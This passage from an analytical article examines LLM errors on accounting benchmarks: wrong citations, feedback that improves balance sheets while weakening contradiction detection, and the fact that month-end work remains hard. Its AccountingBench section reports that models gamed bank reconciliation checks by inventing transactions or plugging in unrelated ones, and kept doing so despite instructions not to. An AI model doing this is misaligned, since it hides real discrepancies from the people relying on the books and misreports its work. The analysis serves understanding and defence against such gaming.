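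| Cites the wrong documents | 3,890 | Look for the entry's details in the documents it cites |
| Missing | 1,033 | List the documents that no entry cites, then read them |
| Extra | 584 | Search for duplicates, and reread the source for the rest |
| Wrong amount | 202 | Compare with the documents, or with the bank statement if the entry involves cash |
| Wrong account | 85 | Apply an accountant's rule for that type of transaction |

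Two thirds of the errors are wrong citations, which affected 93.1% of the cases. They don't change any figure on the balance sheet, so no arithmetic check can find them. To be marked correct, an entry must cite exactly the expected set of documents. In the foreign exchange case, a model that cited the bank statement for the payment would be marked wrong even though the payment appears there. Some of the 3,890 errors are therefore probably incomplete or debatable citations.

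Still, wrong citations make it less useful to require a model to name its source. A program that looks up the cited document can confirm an amount only if the citation leads to the right page. On the smaller set of cases, 52% of the entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. Stronger instructions about citations reduced this by only 1.4 percentage points. Giving the model only the relevant documents reduced it by 26.4 points, so the main difficulty seems to be choosing between similar documents. In practice, removing the irrelevant documents beforehand requires doing part of the task.

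The scoring program pairs a model's entry with an expected one only if they differ in one respect, so an entry with both a wrong amount and a wrong citation counts as one missing entry and one extra. Up to 584 of the 1,033 missing entries could be of this kind, which leaves at least 449 with no counterpart.

A list of uncited documents resembles the numbered transfer slips at the depots, because the numbering comes from outside the model. The list would falsely flag distractors, and it would miss an omission if another entry cites the same document. But it takes little work to produce, and it addresses the error that Grok-4.3 apparently made most often.

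The 202 entries with wrong amounts have the right accounts and documents. The benchmark labels them arithmetic errors, but a misread figure or a wrong exchange rate would look the same. A bank statement provides an independent check on the errors that change the cash balance, but not on those that leave it unchanged, as the materials example shows. A trial balance misses wrong accounts, and a list of permitted accounts only catches an account that doesn't exist.

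Replay works well against faulty addition, which spoiled at least 150 of Gemini's 480 balance sheets, but does little about faulty entries. A developer can eliminate the addition errors by having code write the balance sheet, but still needs the source documents to deal with faulty entries.

### Showing the model the difference

Software can return the result of a failed check to the model instead of only recording it. Tumpati and colleagues tried this on the smaller set of 143 cases. A program replayed the model's entries and listed how each section of the submitted balance sheet differed from the result. For example, it might report that the model had submitted current assets of $48,500 while its entries gave $51,300. The program didn't provide the correct answers, and the model had one chance to revise.

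The share of correct reported sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points for Gemini, Qwen and Claude Haiku. In 45 cases, Gemini had written entries that led to the right sheet but reported a wrong one. Feedback corrected 84.4% of these cases. Generating three new answers and using a program with access to the ledger to choose one corrected only 28.9%.

The gain from feedback is large, but the feedback contained the replayed totals, so the model could often fix its sheet by copying them. A program that wrote the sheet directly from the entries would do about as well. Gemini gained 32.5 points from feedback, and its gap on the full set was 31.3 points.

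Feedback also reduced the rate at which the models identified contradictory documents, by 13 points for Gemini, 17 for Qwen and 52 for Haiku. The smaller set has only 23 contradictory cases, so these drops amount to about 3, 4 and 12 cases. Gemini's could easily be chance and Qwen's is weak evidence, but Haiku's is too large to dismiss. A second round of feedback raised Gemini's gain in correct sheets to 35.8 points and its loss in detection to 21.7 points, this time with a confidence interval that excludes zero.

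According to the researchers, the differences direct the model towards reconciling the figures and away from asking whether the documents make sense. In the case of the expired tax certificate, a model's entries and balance sheet can agree perfectly even though both rely on an invoice that charged no tax. The feedback then shows no difference, although the model should have stopped.

The paper's explanation is plausible but incomplete, because it covers only models that fail to report a contradiction on their first attempt. Those cases would have counted as failures without feedback too. For the rate to fall, some models must have failed to give a code that they would have given without feedback. Perhaps some reported the contradiction but wrote a balance sheet anyway, then withdrew the code when they received the differences. Counting the models that changed a correct code after feedback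 would show whether this happened.

Across the six models, only 60% of attempts correctly identified an invoice whose subtotal, tax and total didn't add up, compared with 98% for a bank statement with a wrong closing balance. A program that reads the amounts correctly can check both sums every time without a model. Running these checks on the documents before the model starts would also keep later feedback from hiding the result.

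### Closing one company's books

Penrose, a team of AI researchers in New York, ran a longer test called AccountingBench in 2025. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, it used a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. Models had to close the books each month, which means recording and correcting the month's transactions until the accounts are final. Their balances were compared with a certified accountant's. After the first month, the strongest models were typically within 1%.

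Readers quoted Penrose's report in a Hacker News discussion, which frontpage reproduces, and four members of the benchmark team answered questions there. The models had the company's chart of accounts and eight months of past transactions to learn from. They could query the data and write their own programs. Part of the job was to reconcile the ledger with the bank balance by finding the transactions that explained any difference.

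The models did much worse in later months but kept passing the reconciliation checks. Penrose found they did this partly by inventing transactions or pulling in unrelated ones with convenient amounts. In one log, a model struggling with positive and negative signs wrote, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference."

Suppose the ledger shows $50,000 in cash and the bank statement shows $49,200, because nobody has recorded an $800 payment to a supplier. The correct entry reduces both cash and the debt to the supplier by $800. If the model instead records an old $800 software subscription a second time, cash also falls to $49,200 and the check passes. The balance sheet still balances, but recorded debts are $800 too high and recorded profit is $800 too low. Someone may then pay the supplier twice.

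The bank balance is an independent control total, like the one that strengthened the depot checks, but the case for such totals depends on the model not trying to match them. When the model can see the target and add entries freely, a mistake no longer has to match by coincidence, and the probability *q* of a matching mistake can approach 1.

Requiring the model to use real transactions has limited value, because many groups of transactions can add up to the same difference. Suppose there are 1,000 past transactions, each under $10,000. They form about 166 million groups of three, but a sum under $30,000 can take only 3 million values in whole cents. On average, about 55 groups match each possible difference exactly. Real amounts are less evenly spread, but a group of transactions that adds up to the difference is still weak evidence that it caused the difference. The dates and payers' names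 have to fit as well.

Team members said that telling the models not to game the checks reduced the behaviour at first, but the models eventually stopped following the instruction. Wrong balances also carried over from month to month. In some later months, a bank account's opening balance in the ledger differed from the statement by more than $100,000, and the models either did nothing or made a superficial attempt to fix it. The team cleared the models' context every month, so an overlong prompt can't be the whole explanation.

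Not all the errors came from forcing a balance. One model classified a hosting bill as a software subscription, when it belonged to the cost of providing the company's service. This is an ordinary misclassification, and it leaves the cash balance correct.

One company's books are enough to prove that a model can pass a bank reconciliation with false entries, but they are little evidence of how often this happens elsewhere. Penrose ran each experiment three times and charted the run with the highest final accuracy, though its examples could come from any run. The models date from mid-2025. Penrose wrote that a human accountant would never behave this way. One commenter replied that bookkeepers commonly create entries to make accounts agree, and another called these plug entries. Neither commenter gave figures for comparison.

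### Month-end work in 2026

This kind of work is still hard for newer models. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on 160 tasks, such as reconciling accounts and posting transactions, set in the records of ten fictional companies. Accountants wrote the tasks and the grading criteria for each. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the criteria on average. Each model attempted each task eight times, and none solved more than 2.6% of the tasks every time.

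Mercor, which built the benchmark with the finance software firm Ramp, also examined why the three leading models failed. In *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, Kern, Bennett and colleagues (2026) attribute 53 of 74 failures to faulty reasoning and far fewer to missing information. They describe how a model may correctly find a discrepancy early on, then omit it from the final journal entry or contradict it.

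This is related to what Penrose saw, because in both cases the final books hide a problem the model had encountered. But forgetting a discrepancy is different from inventing a transaction, and Kern and colleagues don't report how often current models force a balance with plug entries. Their benchmark confirms that month-end work remains difficult. Each task starts from a company frozen at the end of a month, so the benchmark can't show whether a model's errors build up over a year.

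Penrose's findings are compatible with the claim in Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*, because that test covered only classification. Digits, which sells accounting software, compared models with outsourced accountants on 2,000 transactions from four businesses. There was no balance to reach and no earlier month to build on. ERP News describes another test in which accuracy was above 90% for classification and journal entries but dropped significantly on month-end work. AccountingBench's models also did well at the start, when the opening balances were clean.

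### Is the check at fault, or the reward for passing it?

A member of Penrose's team described the errors as closer to reward hacking than to hallucination. Reward hacking means satisfying a measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to encourage. This suggests that the fault lies in rewarding a model for passing checks, rather than in the checks themselves. A program that tests the finished ledger and reports only to a person can't lead the model to invent anything.

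This defence is correct but incomplete. The bank comparison was sound, and without it nobody would have known that the books disagreed with the statement. Suppose half of a model's ledgers are correct and pass the check, and a tenth of the wrong ones also pass. If the model never sees the check, 55 of every 100 ledgers pass and 50 of those are correct, so a ledger that passes is correct about 91% of the time.

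Now suppose the model revises each failed ledger until it passes. If it corrects 30 of the 45 failed ledgers and forces the other 15 to balance, 80 of the 100 are correct, up from 50. But all 100 pass, so a ledger that passes has only an 80% chance of being right. The 15 forced ledgers are also harder to repair than before, because no failed check flags them for review.

Whether feedback is worth giving depends partly on how many of the failures the model forces into balance, and on whether anyone would otherwise have examined them. A company with no bookkeeper to spare may be better off with 80 correct ledgers, but losing the warnings matters more to an auditor, who has to decide which ledgers to open.

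The evidence doesn't fully support blaming rewards alone. In FinBalance, the software showed Haiku the differences once, without rewarding agreement or making it keep trying, and Haiku's detection of contradictions still fell sharply. Earlier training may already have taught the model to treat any reported difference as something to remove. Separating the two explanations would take an experiment with the same ledgers and the same check under three conditions: the model never sees the result, sees it, or has to pass before it can continue. Neither benchmark made that comparison.

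Removing the reward also doesn't prevent errors that the check cannot detect. GPT-5's balance sheets were wrong more than half the time in a first attempt, when the model had no feedback to exploit.

Developers can keep most of the benefit of feedback by limiting what the model may do in response. Code can write the balance sheet from the entries, so that the model never has to adjust one to fit the other. For a bank difference, the software can require every new entry to cite a document from the right period that no other entry has used, and can check the date and amount. This rule would also reject some correct entries, because Gemini often cited the wrong documents.

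The model also needs an acceptable way to report a difference it can't explain. If it can finish the month only by bringing the difference to zero, a plug entry lets it finish, just as an invented value lets it fill in a required field. The software could instead let the model leave the unexplained $800 in a separate account, with a note of what it had already checked. The books would still agree with the bank, and a person would know that the $800 still had to be traced.
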